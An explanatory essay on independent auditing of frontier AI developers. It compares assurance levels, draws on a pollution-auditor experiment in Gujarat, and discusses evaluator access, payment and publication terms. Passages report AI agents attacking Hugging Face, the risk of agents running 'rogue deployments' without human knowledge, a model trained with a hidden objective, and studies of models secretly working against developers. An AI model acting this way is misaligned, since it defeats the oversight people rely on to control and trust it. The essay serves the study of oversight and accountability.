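Auditors can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "the company followed its framework in all material respects", with high confidence but not certainty. For limited assurance, they do less work, often mostly interviews and checks for odd figures, and state only that they found nothing to suggest a problem. EU law requires reasonable assurance from the auditors of large online platforms.

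Suppose a developer fails to monitor 5% of its test runs. An auditor who checks 60 random runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one unmonitored run, while an auditor who checks 10 has a 40% chance. The second auditor could therefore truthfully report finding no failures 60% of the time.

Both kinds of opinion compare what the developer did with a set of criteria. The comparison means little if the developer wrote the criteria, because one that promised only "appropriate testing" could hardly fail. Useful criteria are written by someone else, apply to every developer, and are specific enough that a developer could fail to meet them.

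Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that can be cleanly verified, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. These are good reasons not to ask an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but an auditor could already check simpler claims, such as a company's claim that its monitoring covered every training run.

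### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had technicians repeat the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, a process called back-checking. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more for accurate readings.

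Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the back-checks put the figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. (Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, describes audits under the old system as 80% more likely to be falsely favourable. That understates the effect, because an 80% fall means the old rate was five times the new one.)

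Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they too reported more truthfully for the plants in the new system, so incompetence does not explain the false readings. The plants in the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the state regulator could punish or close those with very high readings. Honest audits might achieve less where nobody acts on them.

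### When there is nothing to measure

Random assignment and central payment could work in any field with a pool of interchangeable auditors. If only four organisations can assess a frontier model, each will soon be assigned to the same developer again.

Back-checks are harder to apply to risk estimates. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests that one of them is wrong or lying. But two honest teams' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe may differ by a factor of 100, as they did at the ammonia plant. With differences that large, a reviewer who shaded an estimate to please a client could easily go undetected.

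A second team can check some parts of an AI assessment by rerunning a test, recounting the refusals or comparing the list of training runs with the monitoring logs. For the other parts, organisers can test reviewers on cases with known answers. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the same exercise could show whether reviewers can find a problem and how much access they need.

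Gujarat also had a pollution limit that the plants could not change, and a cluster of readings just below it helped reveal the false reports. A developer that sets its own thresholds can pass by changing them, without the auditor reporting anything false.

### Who selects and who pays

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies also signed the voluntary White House accord that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that developers pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

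The companies choose these evaluators themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, also needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends to work at OpenAI. Screening for security risks is reasonable, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic.

Payment arrangements vary more. METR is funded by donations, and its *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot at OpenAI either. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they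 assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the managers of the joint group may care a good deal about keeping it.

Suppose a reviewer earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. It would lose $10 million if its report led the developer to end the contract. If a public agency assigned reviewers at random and paid them from a levy on developers, a reviewer's future work would not depend on whether the developer liked its report. Illinois instead leaves each developer to hire its own auditor for the yearly audits, which one law firm expects to start in January 2028. The plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors before the experiment.

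California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register helps critics of a developer identify its auditor, but it does not change who pays the auditor.

The UK AI Security Institute avoids the problem of payment because it is a government body funded by taxpayers. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But the Institute tests models by agreement with developers, so it too depends on their willingness to give access.

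### Access, time and freedom to publish

The terms differ widely even among evaluators at the same company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of OpenAI's agreements:

| Evaluator | Access | Time | Publication |
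|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | One review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
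| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and their records | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses; OpenAI can request other redactions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the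 assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord but not the September pledge.

Interviews matter because employees know which questions a reviewer has failed to ask. But Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

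Access during development also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. This makes the ban on publishing results about internal-only models a serious restriction. Although the public will not see Transluce's complete findings, people with authority will, because Transluce will give them to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

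A review can also come too late to affect the decision to release a model. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6 appeared in March and May 2026, after the model's release in February, though they could still improve the next assessment.

### What reviewers had done by December 2026

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and SecureBio had published a pilot review of one. METR had also investigated the attack on Hugging Face together with Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

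The broadest exercise was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. The report came out in May, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack makes METR's warning look well founded, though one incident cannot validate the whole assessment.

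The companies could not veto this report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. If six companies enter such an exercise and the two with the worst results leave, readers will see four fairly good results and have no way of knowing about the others. METR also let companies remove or anonymise non-public information, and mentioned a removal only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions.

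METR's November study examined Anthropic alone, in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted by ETV Bharat, describes this study as separate from the embedded programme.

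By December, that embedded programme and OpenAI's had barely begun, and neither seems to have produced a public assessment. OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its job closer to consulting than to auditing.

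### Can so few people check so much?

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant who thinks that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but Krell points out that large banks are assigned whole teams of examiners and have decades of examined practice. METR's November study took about 28 person-weeks.

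A small team can test a narrow claim well by checking a random sample. But sampling won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to record, so a small team should not give an opinion on the whole company.

Developers also worry about security, since every reviewer is another person who could leak a secret. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality and restricts information on unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. These measures make it easier to justify giving access, but they don't settle what to publish, as Anthropic's redaction of METR's November study shows. Giving a regulator the full version would at least let someone outside the company check the reasoning.

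In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises the more basic problem that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings, including its criticism of Anthropic's survey and its doubts about the early-warning threshold. These findings are good evidence that METR does not simply approve what it reads, but weaker evidence that it publishes everything it would if its access were secure. METR acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies affected its four-company report, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A legal right of access would protect a reviewer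 better than companies' goodwill does.

Finally, a limited review may reassure people more than it should. Someone who hears that METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report may not realise that METR reviewed only the section on automated research. Transluce plans to disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. That should help careful readers, but probably not the larger number who see only a headline.

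### Questions to ask of an audit report

1. Did the reviewer check that the firm followed its method, check that the method was sound, or redo the assessment?
2. Who wrote the criteria, and what result would have led to a negative opinion?
3. Does the reviewer give reasonable assurance, limited assurance or neither, and how many cases did the reviewer test?
4. Who chose and paid the reviewer, what other business do they have together, and can the firm end the arrangement?
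5. What did the reviewer ask to see, and what did the firm refuse?
6. How many people did the work, for how long, and did they finish before the firm made its decision?
7. What did the firm remove from the published version, and could it have stopped publication?
8. Has anyone repeated part of the reviewer's work or tested whether the reviewer can find a known fault?
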